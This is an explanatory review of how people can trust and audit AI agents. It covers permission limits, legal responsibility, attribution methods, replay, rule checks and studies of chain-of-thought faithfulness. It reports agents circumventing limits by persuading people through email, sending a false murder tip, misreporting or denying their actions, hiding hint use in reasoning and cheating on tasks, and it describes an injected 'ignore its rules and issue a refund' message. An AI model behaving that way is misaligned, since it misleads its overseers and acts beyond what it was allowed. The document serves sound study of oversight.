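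Shavit and colleagues suggest testing the parts of a job separately. One early developer of an agent for troubleshooting cloud services wrote separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. But an agent that does each part well may still fail to combine them, and nobody can list every situation it will meet. Shavit and colleagues conclude that there are few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to actual use.

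Safety engineers have a more systematic approach, which Al-Refai and colleagues want to extend to agents. The engineers specify the conditions in which a system should work, called its operational design domain, and require the system to detect when it has left those conditions and switch to a safe fallback. Al-Refai and colleagues also want graded certification of the kind used in aviation, which requires stricter evidence when the danger is greater. This approach should suit an agent that manages part of a power grid, but it is much harder to apply to a general assistant, because the developer cannot say in advance what people will ask it to do.

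Track record is the most direct alternative to explanation, since both help people predict whether an agent will succeed. Track record is probably the better guide for frequent, similar tasks with results that are easy to check, where reading reasons would waste time. Explanation becomes more valuable as tasks become less familiar. If the treasurer knew that the agent had chosen all six rehearsal halls on price alone, she would expect trouble with the concert despite the agent's perfect record.

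### Permission limits and reversible actions

A person needs less trust in an agent that can do less damage. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei, 2026) argues that older methods of access control assume that trusted code determines what a program will request, whereas an agent chooses its own requests. It proposes granting an agent a set of permitted effects for each task instead of a list of tools. Under this approach, the traveller would allow the agent to make one payment of up to €80 to this airline for changing this ticket, instead of giving it general permission to use her card.

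The limit has to be in software that the model can't override. If the surrounding software had blocked every form submission, Claude Haiku 4.5 could not have sent its false murder tip, however it interpreted its instructions. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, sees this as an advantage of agents over a language model on its own, because engineers can inspect and restrict the connections between an agent's components. In her view, trust depends less on the model than on the design of the whole system. Her example is her grandmother renewing a passport through an AI system, which should send the application only to the passport office, and should pass it to a human clerk if something fails.

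Making actions reversible also reduces the loss. Suppose the airline let the traveller cancel a new booking until midnight for €20, so that a wrong flight cost her €20 instead of €180. She could then let the agent that succeeds 85 per cent of the time pay without checking first, and gain an average of €14 per errand instead of losing €10. This assumes that she discovers every wrong booking by midnight. If she discovered only half, her average gain would fall to €2. Anthropic discovered the false tip far too late for such a deadline to have helped.

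Strict limits make an agent less useful, since one that may not pay leaves the traveller to pay. An agent may also find a way around them. Shavit and colleagues describe one that is barred from an action but can send email, so it persuades somebody else to do it. Limits are especially weak against bad choices among permitted actions. The 06:15 with a bag and the 09:40 without one both cost no more than €80, so the payment limit would allow either, and the agent could still book the flight the traveller didn't want. Wei's central claim that people should control agents through authorisation, "not model alignment", therefore seems too strong, because authorisation can restrict an agent's actions but can't make it choose well among those it is allowed.

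Limits replace explanation for any action that the software blocks, because the traveller does not need to know why an agent tried to do something it cannot do. But Shavit and colleagues note that a user who must approve an action needs enough context to understand its implications, so an approval prompt is useful only if it comes with a good explanation.

### Responsibility in law

People routinely trust strangers whose competence they can't judge, such as surgeons and electricians, partly because the law holds them responsible for their mistakes. The companies that provide agents could be held responsible in the same way. If the provider had to refund €120 of the €180 that a wrong booking costs, the traveller would lose only €60. Delegating would then be worthwhile if the agent succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time, instead of 90. If the agent failed on 15 per cent of errands, the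 provider would pay an average of €18 per errand and so have a strong reason to improve the agent. Each wrong booking would still cost €180, but more of that cost would fall on the provider, which could prevent the mistakes.

It can be hard to decide who is responsible when an agent causes harm. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company operating the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have done the shopping herself, and the airline could have insisted on a human buyer, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. They also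 want society to agree on basic precautions for each party, so that a court could see who had neglected theirs.

The right allocation of responsibility depends on the setting. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a doctor using a diagnostic agent in a hospital might bear more responsibility than a patient using a similar agent sold as a consumer app. In the patient's case, more would fall on the app's maker. They also mention more radical proposals, such as making agents legal persons with compulsory insurance. The insurance could pay for damage, but blaming the agent alone would leave nobody with a reason to prevent it. They therefore do not count an AI system on its own as an accountable party.

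A further proposal is to hold agents or their providers to fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty and care that a trustee owes a beneficiary or a lawyer owes a client. A fiduciary has to act in the other person's interests and avoid or disclose conflicts of interest. These duties suit delegation well because the law developed them for people who must hand over power to someone they can't fully supervise. A fiduciary provider could not quietly design its agent to recommend whichever flights pay the best commission, as an ordinary seller may. In practice the duty would have to fall on the provider, since an agent has no money to pay compensation and no licence to lose.

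Even a perfectly loyal agent could make mistakes, such as misreading the baggage rules. The duty of care would cover the provider's carelessness, but not necessarily every mistake by a carefully built agent. A provider might also find it hard to be loyal to everyone it serves. If two choirs using the same agent want the only hall free on a Saturday, the agent can't book it for both.

Any legal remedy comes after the harm. It may be enough for a lost deposit, but it would not restore the law professor's lecture notes, and few people would go to court over €180. Alglave lists practical ways to challenge a decision and to have an error corrected as separate requirements for trust, and notes that correcting errors needs legal and regulatory support as well as good engineering.

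Legal responsibility can reduce how much an individual needs to understand, just as a patient need not follow every step of an operation. But it makes explanations and records more important to whoever has to settle a dispute. If a traveller suspected that an AI agent had steered her towards a partner airline, she would need to know which other flights it had found and why it had rejected them, because the final price would not prove her suspicion.

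## How an agent's run can be explained

Most methods of explaining AI were designed for systems that turn one input into one output, such as the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. An agent's run contains many outputs, and each becomes part of the input for the next step. These methods can still explain a single step, but someone who wants to know how a run went wrong needs other kinds of explanation.

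### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

A feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output. LIME is one way to calculate such scores. Another is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. In SHAP, the features of an input take the place of the people and the model's output takes the place of the proceeds. The score of feature i is

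φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins that set. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. So φ_i is the average change that feature i makes, over every order in which someone could reveal the features to the model.

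Suppose the traveller's bank has a model that scores card payments for fraud from 0 to 100, using only the country and the hour. Her agent pays a foreign airline at two in the morning, and the payment scores 70.

| What the model has | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10 |
| Country only | 20 |
| Hour only | 30 |
| Both | 70 |

The country adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. The hour adds 20 if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its value is 35. The two values add up to 60 points, which is the difference between the model's output for this payment and its output with no information about the payment.

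According to *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), the Shapley value is the only attribution with a certain set of reasonable properties, including adding up to the right total and giving zero to a feature that makes no difference. One model can still have several sets of Shapley values, which *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) traces partly to the different ways of "turning off" a feature. For example, if the bank compared the payment with a domestic one at noon that scored 5, the two values would have to add up to 65. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features (30 features form more than a billion sets), so software usually estimates the values.

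The bank could use these scores to answer a customer who asks why it blocked her payment, but the traveller may have a different kind of question. In the earlier run, her agent misread the booking, noted that she had no checked bag and bought the 09:40. An attribution for the payment command might give high scores to the price limit, the fare and the note about the bag. Those scores could be accurate, because the agent did pay for a flight that seemed to meet her conditions. But they wouldn't show that the note was false, or that the agent had written it two steps earlier. Someone would have to compare the note with the booking to find the error.

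### A run as a sequence

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, express the difference in notation. A classifier is a function y = f(x), which turns an input x into an output y. A run is a sequence:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s_t is the agent's state at step t, a_t is the action it takes and o_t is the resulting observation. In the flight errand, s₀ includes the traveller's instruction and the list of tools, a₀ opens her booking, and o₀ is the page with her Thursday flight, her checked bag and the €35 change fee. s₁ includes all of that. In the run with the misreading, o₀ is correct, but the false note enters the state just afterwards and affects every later action.

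Some researchers have adapted attribution to this sequence by scoring earlier parts of the run instead of features. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) does this to find what drove an action, such as a stored memory or a tool's result, whether or not the action was a mistake. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests two simple methods on about 1,350 runs. In each run, a language model, with human review, had labelled the main cause of one action. The better method deletes each earlier part in turn and measures how much less likely the action becomes. It ranked the labelled cause first in 54 per cent of runs. For unsafe actions, it ranked the cause first 85 per cent of the time when the cause came immediately before the action, but 37 per cent when it came earlier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs may have other plausible explanations,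 so a few of these misses may be defensible.

### Plans and stated reasons

If the agent shows its plan before it starts, the traveller can see how it has understood the errand and correct any misunderstanding. She might notice that the plan doesn't mention her bag. But a plan can't show what the agent hasn't discovered yet, such as a fare that doesn't include the bag.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how many failures a plan could reveal. For *AgentRx*, a tool for diagnosing failed runs, they went through 170 of them by hand and marked the first error from which the agent never recovered. These are three of their nine categories, as shares of the failures in each group:

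| Error | Retail customer service | Cloud-service incidents | Web and file tasks | Mixed tasks from earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made the wrong plan for the user's goal | 15% | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| It departed from its instructions or plan | 21% | 24% | 18% | 33% |
| It misread the result of a tool | 21% | 33% | 34% | 33% |

A user who read the plan could have caught only the errors in the top row, because the others arose during the run. In retail, another third of the failures happened because the agent lacked information it needed, and a plan might have prompted the user to supply some of it.

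A reasoning trace can include what the agent learns during the run. At the third step it might read, "With a bag the 09:40 is over the limit, so I will try the 06:15." This gives a reason for choosing one action over the alternatives, which a plain record of actions cannot do. But the model writes these reasons itself, and they may not match what drove the choice. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the action and result that followed. The traveller could then see that the agent wrote that it would check the baggage rules but paid without opening them.

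### Logs and sources of evidence

Ordinary software records the action log, so the log does not depend on the model's account of itself. But it does not contain the agent's reasons and can take a long time to read. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent about 20 minutes on each retail run, which typically had 36 steps, and 62.5 hours on all 170 runs.

Even a complete log may not settle which step caused a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study of failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents pass work to one another. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent. The study, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), attributes some of the difficulty to language models' trouble finding a particular detail in a long text. Newer methods do better. AgentRx, for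 example, found the exact step in 43 per cent of retail failures and 82.5 per cent of cloud-service failures, where a typical run had only three steps.

Another kind of explanation links each of the agent's statements to the page or tool result that supports it. In one of Barke and colleagues' cases, a shop's agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx counted the options in the tool's reply and found the number was wrong. Such links can expose an unsupported statement, but they don't prove that the source influenced the agent or that the source is accurate.

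*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents software that combines the log with its evidence in a report for ordinary users. The software divides the agent's goal into requirements, such as "the flight leaves on Friday morning" and "the ticket covers the traveller's luggage". At each step it records whether the agent behaves as if a requirement is settled and whether anything in the log supports that. If the agent paid for the ticket without considering luggage, the report would mark the luggage requirement as "ungrounded".

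The misread booking would be harder to catch because the framework also accepts the agent's own notes as evidence, though it labels them separately from tool outputs. The false note that the traveller has no bag would probably count as support, so the report would show no conflict between the agent's behaviour and the evidence. A careful reader might still notice that the only support came from the agent.

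To test the reports, a human annotator filled in the same form from the logs of 32 runs. The software reproduced 82 per cent of the annotator's entries on average, while a language model that filled in the form directly reproduced 6 per cent. One wrong detail made an entry count as wrong. Vineis and colleagues also had the model write plain summaries straight from the logs, and human evaluation found 46 per cent of these unfaithful to the log. A second language model rated most of the summaries good overall, but the human ratings were good for fewer than a third. The summaries came from a small, cheap model, and a stronger one might have written better ones. Any explanation that relies on the log will also miss events that the software did not record.

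### What-if comparisons and replay

An engineer can test whether a step caused a bad result by replacing it and rerunning everything after it. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts the step as responsible for a failure if the result changes. This test avoids the common mistake, when reading logs, of blaming the step that did the damage. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out the decision made in the step before.

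A single rerun proves little because the model picks its actions partly at random. Shah therefore redoes a step many times without changing anything else before it, lets the agent continue each time, and compares how often the result is bad. Suppose an engineer does this 100 times for each step of the run with the misread booking, using an imitation payment tool:

| Step redone | Reruns that end with the bag missing |
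|---|---|
| 1. Open the booking | 20 |
| 2. Note "no checked bag" and search for flights | 20 |
| 3. Request the price of the 09:40 | 98 |
| 4. Pay | 100 |

Redoing the first step fixes most of the runs, even though that step was correct, because the agent gets another chance to read the booking correctly. Shah's rule is to pick the last step where redoing it still makes a clear difference. Here that is the second step, where the agent wrote the false note.

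Some failures need two mistakes, and the Shapley value can divide the blame between them. Steps now take the place of features, and v(S) is the chance of failure when the steps in S stay as they were and the agent redoes the others. Shah tested this on an artificial process that fails only if two steps both go wrong, which each does 30 per cent of the time. The chance of failure is 9 per cent if the agent redoes both, 30 per cent if it redoes one and 100 per cent if it redoes neither. Each step's Shapley value is therefore

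½ × (30 − 9) + ½ × (100 − 30) = 45.5

The two values add up to 91, the difference between redoing both steps and redoing neither. Testing one step at a time would give each step 70 points, for a total of 140. Shah's software estimated the values at 44 and 45.

Shah tested the method only on artificial processes with causes planted in advance. Real tasks are harder to test because nobody can buy and return a plane ticket 100 times, and simulated tools may behave differently from real ones. An engineer also has to change the agent's text and the outside world together. If she deletes the payment from the text but doesn't undo the purchase, she tests a situation that could not have occurred.

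What-if comparisons can also reveal surprising influences on a model that the log of a single run can't show. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers changed the apparent source of a wrong claim but kept its wording the same. Models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

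Any such comparison depends on replay, restoring a saved state and letting the agent continue from it. Replay on its own shows whether a behaviour is stable. If the agent chooses the 06:15 in all 20 reruns, the traveller can expect the same choice next time, but she still doesn't know why the agent chose it.

Replay can also be inaccurate without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and started five copies from each. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states didn't include the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. The final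 grade was the same throughout, so comparing results alone would have missed the problem.

The simulation did not include a language model, which would add randomness of its own. Shah notes that models hosted on a company's servers can give different answers to the same input even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure how well a replay matches the original run before using it to explain anything.

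### Checks against a list of rules

Someone can also check a run against rules for how the agent should behave. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) introduce AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to look for violations in the log. They tested it on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule about procedure in 48 of 58 runs that ended with a perfect result.

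In one of these, a customer with seven flight bookings suspected that some were duplicates. The agent found two that clashed with others and cancelled them as she asked, so the benchmark gave it full marks. AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100, partly because the agent never rechecked the bookings to confirm the cancellations. The agent had also told the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", although its instructions ruled out subjective comments.

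The figure of 48 out of 58 overstates the problem, because the most common violation by far was writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, which rarely does any harm. Other violations were serious, such as the seven times OpenAI's o4-mini changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity. People may learn to ignore a check that reports both kinds without ranking them. AgentPex costs only about two cents and takes about two and a half minutes per run, so companies could easily produce more warnings than anyone would read.

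Rule checks cannot catch a failure that no rule covers, such as booking the wrong one of two flights that both meet the €80 limit. A violation may also be a late result of an earlier error. Barke and colleagues describe an agent that wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on that assumption. Their tool missed this error and focused on a safety filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51.

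### The minimal explanation packet

Since each kind of explanation leaves something out, Chaduvula and colleagues propose combining several in a "minimal explanation packet". The packet contains the explanation itself, the evidence and context behind it, and verification signals, which are checks on whether the explanation is reliable. For a classifier that sorts job advertisements, it might contain SHAP scores, the text of the advertisement, and a measure of how much small changes to the text alter the scores. For an agent, the explanation links reasons to actions, the evidence comes from the run, and the checks include rules and replay.

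Before the flight agent pays for the 06:15, its scaffold could give the traveller this packet:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Explanation | "I chose the 06:15 because it is the only Friday morning flight within €80 that includes your checked bag. The 09:40 costs €73 without a bag." |
| Evidence | Her instruction, the booking page with one checked bag, and the price pages for both flights |
| Verification: arithmetic | €35 change fee + €20 fare difference + €25 bag = €80 |
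| Verification: rules | Stayed within the price limit: yes. Asked about choices the instruction left open: no. |
| Verification: replay | In 20 reruns from the same state, the agent chose the 06:15 13 times and the 09:40 7 times. |
| Verification: what-if | In 20 reruns with no bag in the booking, it chose the 09:40 19 times. |

The what-if result supports the stated reason, because the agent nearly always chose differently when there was no bag to keep. The replay shows that the agent could easily have booked the other flight, which the explanation left out. This gives the traveller a good reason to make the choice herself. If she saw only the explanation, she might think the 06:15 was the obvious choice.

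Forty reruns are excessive for an €80 ticket, so a real packet would probably contain checks that take less work. Chaduvula and colleagues also don't specify how much verification is enough, so a company could include one easy check, such as the arithmetic, and present the packet as verified.

### A test on airline and web tasks

Chaduvula and colleagues tested the rule-checking part of their proposal on two benchmarks. An agent running on o4-mini did 50 customer-service tasks from TAU-bench Airline, such as rebooking and cancelling flights. Another, running on GPT-4.1, did 33 tasks from AssistantBench, which involve finding information on the web. GPT-5 then judged each run against six rules without being told whether the run had succeeded. These are the airline results:

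| Rule | Broken in failed runs | Broken in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions fit the user's goal | 63% | 42% |
| The agent notices errors and recovers | 68% | 68% |
| It keeps consistent track of the situation | 53% | 19% |
| It calls tools correctly | 32% | 45% |
| It chooses suitable tools | 26% | 29% |
| It keeps to a coherent plan | 21% | 13% |

Failed runs differed most clearly from successful ones in how consistently the agent tracked the situation, which the paper calls state tracking. An airline agent tracks state inconsistently if it keeps using an old booking after a customer has changed it. Runs with this problem succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.5 per cent for runs without it.

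The percentages are consistent with 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. If the rule were unrelated to success, the chance of a difference at least this large would be about 3 per cent. If all six rules were unrelated to success, the chance that at least one would show such a difference would be closer to 15 per cent.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The percentages for all six rules imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but another table gives 28 successes and 22 failures. This probably doesn't overturn the main result. Even if three runs without the problem were wrongly counted as successes, the problem would still appear in 45 per cent of failed runs and 21 per cent of successful ones.

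The result is a correlation, though the paper's abstract states that inconsistent tracking "reduces success probability by 49%". Difficult tasks may cause both inconsistency and failure. The judge might also have been more likely to flag faults in a run if the log contained signs that the run was going badly.

The web tasks add little evidence, because only two of the 33 succeeded. The agent chose an unsuitable tool in 48 per cent of the failures and in neither success. Even if unsuitable choices were just as common in successful runs, there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing none in two successes.

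Chaduvula and colleagues then used the airline results to compare rule checks with feature attribution. They fitted a simple model that predicts success from the six rules and calculated SHAP scores for it. Correct use of tools scored 0.415, almost as much as consistent tracking at 0.422. But runs that broke the tool rule succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the others, perhaps because those errors were easy to repair. The scores show which rules help to predict results across 50 runs, but not where a particular run went wrong.

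Chaduvula and colleagues argue that rule checks locate the breakdown in a run. This is plausible, because a broken rule indicates the kind of problem and the judge can point to the step. But unlike Barke and colleagues, they did not compare the judge's findings with errors that people had located, so the experiment doesn't show how often the checks point to the right place.

### Labelling the agent's role at each step

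An agent that produces all these explanations could easily overwhelm its user. Jang and Sundar (2026) address this in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, a position paper by two communication researchers. They argue that people need less routine conversation with an agent than with a chatbot, but more communication that helps them oversee it. Their main suggestion is to label each step with the role the agent is playing:

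- A Converser talks with the user, for instance to clarify what she wants.
- A Curator filters and ranks information from elsewhere.
- A Co-Author helps a person write something that goes out under that person's name.
- A Creator produces material for a wide audience itself.

An agent handling a company's product launch might play all of these roles in one afternoon. It might ask the manager about dates, monitor press coverage of competitors, draft her emails to journalists and publish a press release. Jang and Sundar think the role labels would help her decide what to check. She might check the quality of the sources used in a Curator step, and whether the draft from a Co-Author step matches what she meant.

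They want the labels to appear in a step-by-step account of what the agent did and why, and they think the user should see part of this account as a plan before the run. They also propose explaining uncertainty, for example by warning that the Curator found few sources. When several agents work together, they propose explaining coordination, meaning how the agents divided the work and settled disagreements. This could help users who feel safer when agents agree, as did some of the developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed.

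The labels suit the product launch better than the flight errand. The flight agent is a Converser when it takes the instruction and roughly a Curator when it compares fares, but none of the four roles covers paying. The scheme comes from research on communication, so it has no category for actions that spend money, delete files or cancel bookings, which a user most needs to notice. A fifth label for steps that change something outside the conversation would cover these.

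Jang and Sundar acknowledge that too much explanation can weaken oversight. They note that ChatGPT's agent mode displays more steps than people can review, and they suggest letting users choose which explanations they see and when. In an earlier study they cite, people felt more in control when they could adjust the length and tone of an AI system's answers. But a traveller who turned off explanations of baggage fees because they bored her would also feel in control, until she had to pay an unexpected fee at the airport.

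## Whether an agent's account matches what drove its actions

Suppose the flight agent buys the 06:15 and explains, correctly, that it is the only morning flight for €80 or less that includes a checked bag. Suppose also that the airline's page marked the 06:15 "Recommended", and that the agent would have bought any flight within the €80 limit with that mark. The explanation is then plausible, because the traveller would find it convincing, but not faithful, because it does not reflect what caused the choice.

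A reader can judge an explanation's plausibility from the text alone, but judging its faithfulness requires finding out what the agent would have done without the supposed cause. A faithful explanation can also be unconvincing. "I chose the 06:15 because the page recommended it" is a poor reason for buying a ticket, but the traveller would learn more from it than from a better-sounding explanation that was unfaithful.

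The log can't show whether the bag or the label decided the purchase, because it would look the same either way. Comparing the log with the reasons the model wrote, as the explanation packet of Chaduvula and colleagues does, can still expose false statements about what the agent did. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied what it had done, and a log can be used to refute a denial like that.

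Agents' reports of their own actions may be candid most of the time. *Trilemma* (2026) examined the reasoning traces from 38 cases in which an agent had disclosed something confidential. The agent's later report to the employee concerned usually acknowledged the disclosure, but understated it in about five cases. One agent reported "private reason protected" minutes after describing its wording as "arguably revealing dislike" in its reasoning trace.

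### Testing stated reasons with hints

Researchers usually can't observe why a model gave an answer, so they introduce a known cause and check whether the explanation mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. The disclosure rate covers only the questions on which the answer switched, as *Inference time compute more faithful* explains. If a hint changes 50 of 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 20 of those 50, the rate is 40 per cent.

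The first well-known result came from Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always (A), or a question in which the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The models wrote reasoning that supported their wrong answers, and only 1 of the 426 explanations reviewed mentioned the pattern or the suggestion. Even *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum post that defends written reasoning, accepts that the result refutes the simplest account, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

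Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). It used six kinds of hint:

- an expert's opinion, such as a Stanford professor's
- an answer the model had apparently given earlier
- a visual pattern that marked the right options
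- data attached to the question that included the answer
- grading code that accepted only one option
- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

On average, the hint appeared in Claude's reasoning in 25 per cent of the cases where the model used it, and in R1's in 39 per cent. For the hint about unauthorised access, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Reasoning models did much better than the models of 2023, but they still left out the hint in most of the cases where they used it.

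### What the 2026 tests found

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint. Anyone can download and run these models, so researchers can read their full reasoning. Young searched 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the hint pointed to, looking for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
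|---|---|
| In the reasoning trace and the final answer | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning trace only | 55.4% |
| In the final answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning trace contained a relevant word in about 88 per cent of cases. But a trace can include the word "source" or "pattern" without attributing the answer to the hint, and some wrong answers may have matched the hint by coincidence, so this figure doesn't mean that disclosure has more than tripled since Anthropic's study. Young also cites a companion study in which the measured rate varied by up to 30 points depending on how the text was classified.

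The gap between the reasoning and the final answer is more convincing, although a longer text is more likely to contain any given word. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint in 819 cases. A related word appeared in 93 per cent of its reasoning traces for those cases but in none of its final answers. Models disclosed their use of a hint most often when it involved deferring to a professor. When a hint was based on unauthorised information, the related words usually appeared only in the reasoning.

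An agent is likely to pick up many of its hints from web pages and emails. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the origin of a hint matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with hints about the user's own leanings. The hints appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool. They either summarised the user's leanings or left the model to infer them from material such as emails and browser history.

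Gema and colleagues checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, because a trace can mention a preference in passing without recording that the model acted on it. Let F be the share of answers that follow the user's leaning, and D the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision. The share of answers with unstated tailoring is

U = F × (1 − D)

If 50 of 100 answers follow the leaning and the reasoning states the decision in 20 of those 50, D is 40 per cent (20 of 50) and U is 30 per cent (30 of 100).

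All 15 models stated the decision less often when the signs came from a tool than when they were in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the user's view. U, which measures unstated tailoring, was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher for signs from a tool. Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant fact did not reliably help. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because unstated tailoring became more common when the signs were in the user's message.

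Gema and colleagues also had a second model read each transcript and estimate whether the first had tailored its answer. Given one tailored and one untailored case, it would rate the tailored one higher 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Seeing the first model's reasoning improved this by only 1 or 2 points when the signs were in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when they came from a tool.

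The experiment covers a single step, with a tool call the researchers wrote in advance, so it can't show what happens over a long run. It still resembles the flight agent's situation, because the "Recommended" label would also arrive in a tool result. The agent's reasoning would be less likely to mention the label's influence than if the traveller had recommended the flight herself.

Recent commercial models have the same weakness. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, gave simple hints to 11 models from six families. Every model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that option when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI generally shows outsiders only a summary of its commercial models' reasoning, so GPT-5.5's full reasoning may have mentioned some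 hints that the summary left out.

In these studies, faithfulness varies greatly between models, and hints from tools are a particular problem. The studies count disclosure too differently to show whether faithfulness has risen or fallen since 2025.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) criticised treating written reasoning as a way to interpret a model, and estimated that almost a quarter of recent papers using such reasoning did so. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that hint tests measure the wrong thing. A short text has to leave out most of a computation spread across a whole model, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is a fair point about what the tests measure, but the traveller needs to know about whatever would have changed the purchase. An explanation that leaves out the decisive label is inadequate for her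 whether it is called incomplete or unfaithful.

### Whether the written reasoning affects the action

Researchers have also changed an agent's reasoning to see whether its action changes too. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent handled log files under a rule against moving locked ones. The researchers prepared pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model write its reasoning for each, and swapped the reasoning. The action generally followed the swapped reasoning, even when that reasoning contradicted the history. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found something similar when they moved reasoning from one decision to another in a simple grid world.

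An agent's written reasoning can influence its actions rather than just explain them afterwards, but a reader can't assume that any particular sentence had that influence. When *Computation, Not Memory* edited only the statements about the lock in the agent's reasoning, the agent's move changed in just one pair.

Explanations an agent gives after acting seem less reliable than the reasoning it writes beforehand. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' reasoning. The answers changed, but the models seldom gave the inserted thought as the reason. With the most extreme insertions, Qwen3-235B did so 17.9 per cent of the time. The traveller should therefore prefer the reasoning the agent wrote before it paid over an explanation she asks for the next day.

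### When a task needs written reasoning

The main defence of reasoning traces is that a model can't do some tasks without them. A language model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of internal stages, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before it writes the next piece. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on sufficiently hard tasks, the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, must contain some of the working. People can normally understand this working because models learn from human writing.

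Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from propensity, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it does not need to. This tendency also helps people spot misbehaviour, since models that cheat on a task have often written things like "Let's hack" beforehand. But a change in training could remove the tendency more easily than the necessity.

The usual hints, such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)", require no working. A model can use them without writing anything about them, so low disclosure rates for such hints may be poor evidence about harder tasks. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this with harder hints. METR chose maths problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, so that a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint, and wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. In one, two colleagues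 discuss a brainteaser by email, and the answer to the maths problem is the brainteaser's solution plus four.

In 21,272 runs, the hint was too hard for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the hint. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, which requires the reasoning to mention the hint. A model would pass METR's test if it wrote that it had dreamt the numbers in the hint but then showed its calculation. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard, even when the hints were hard.

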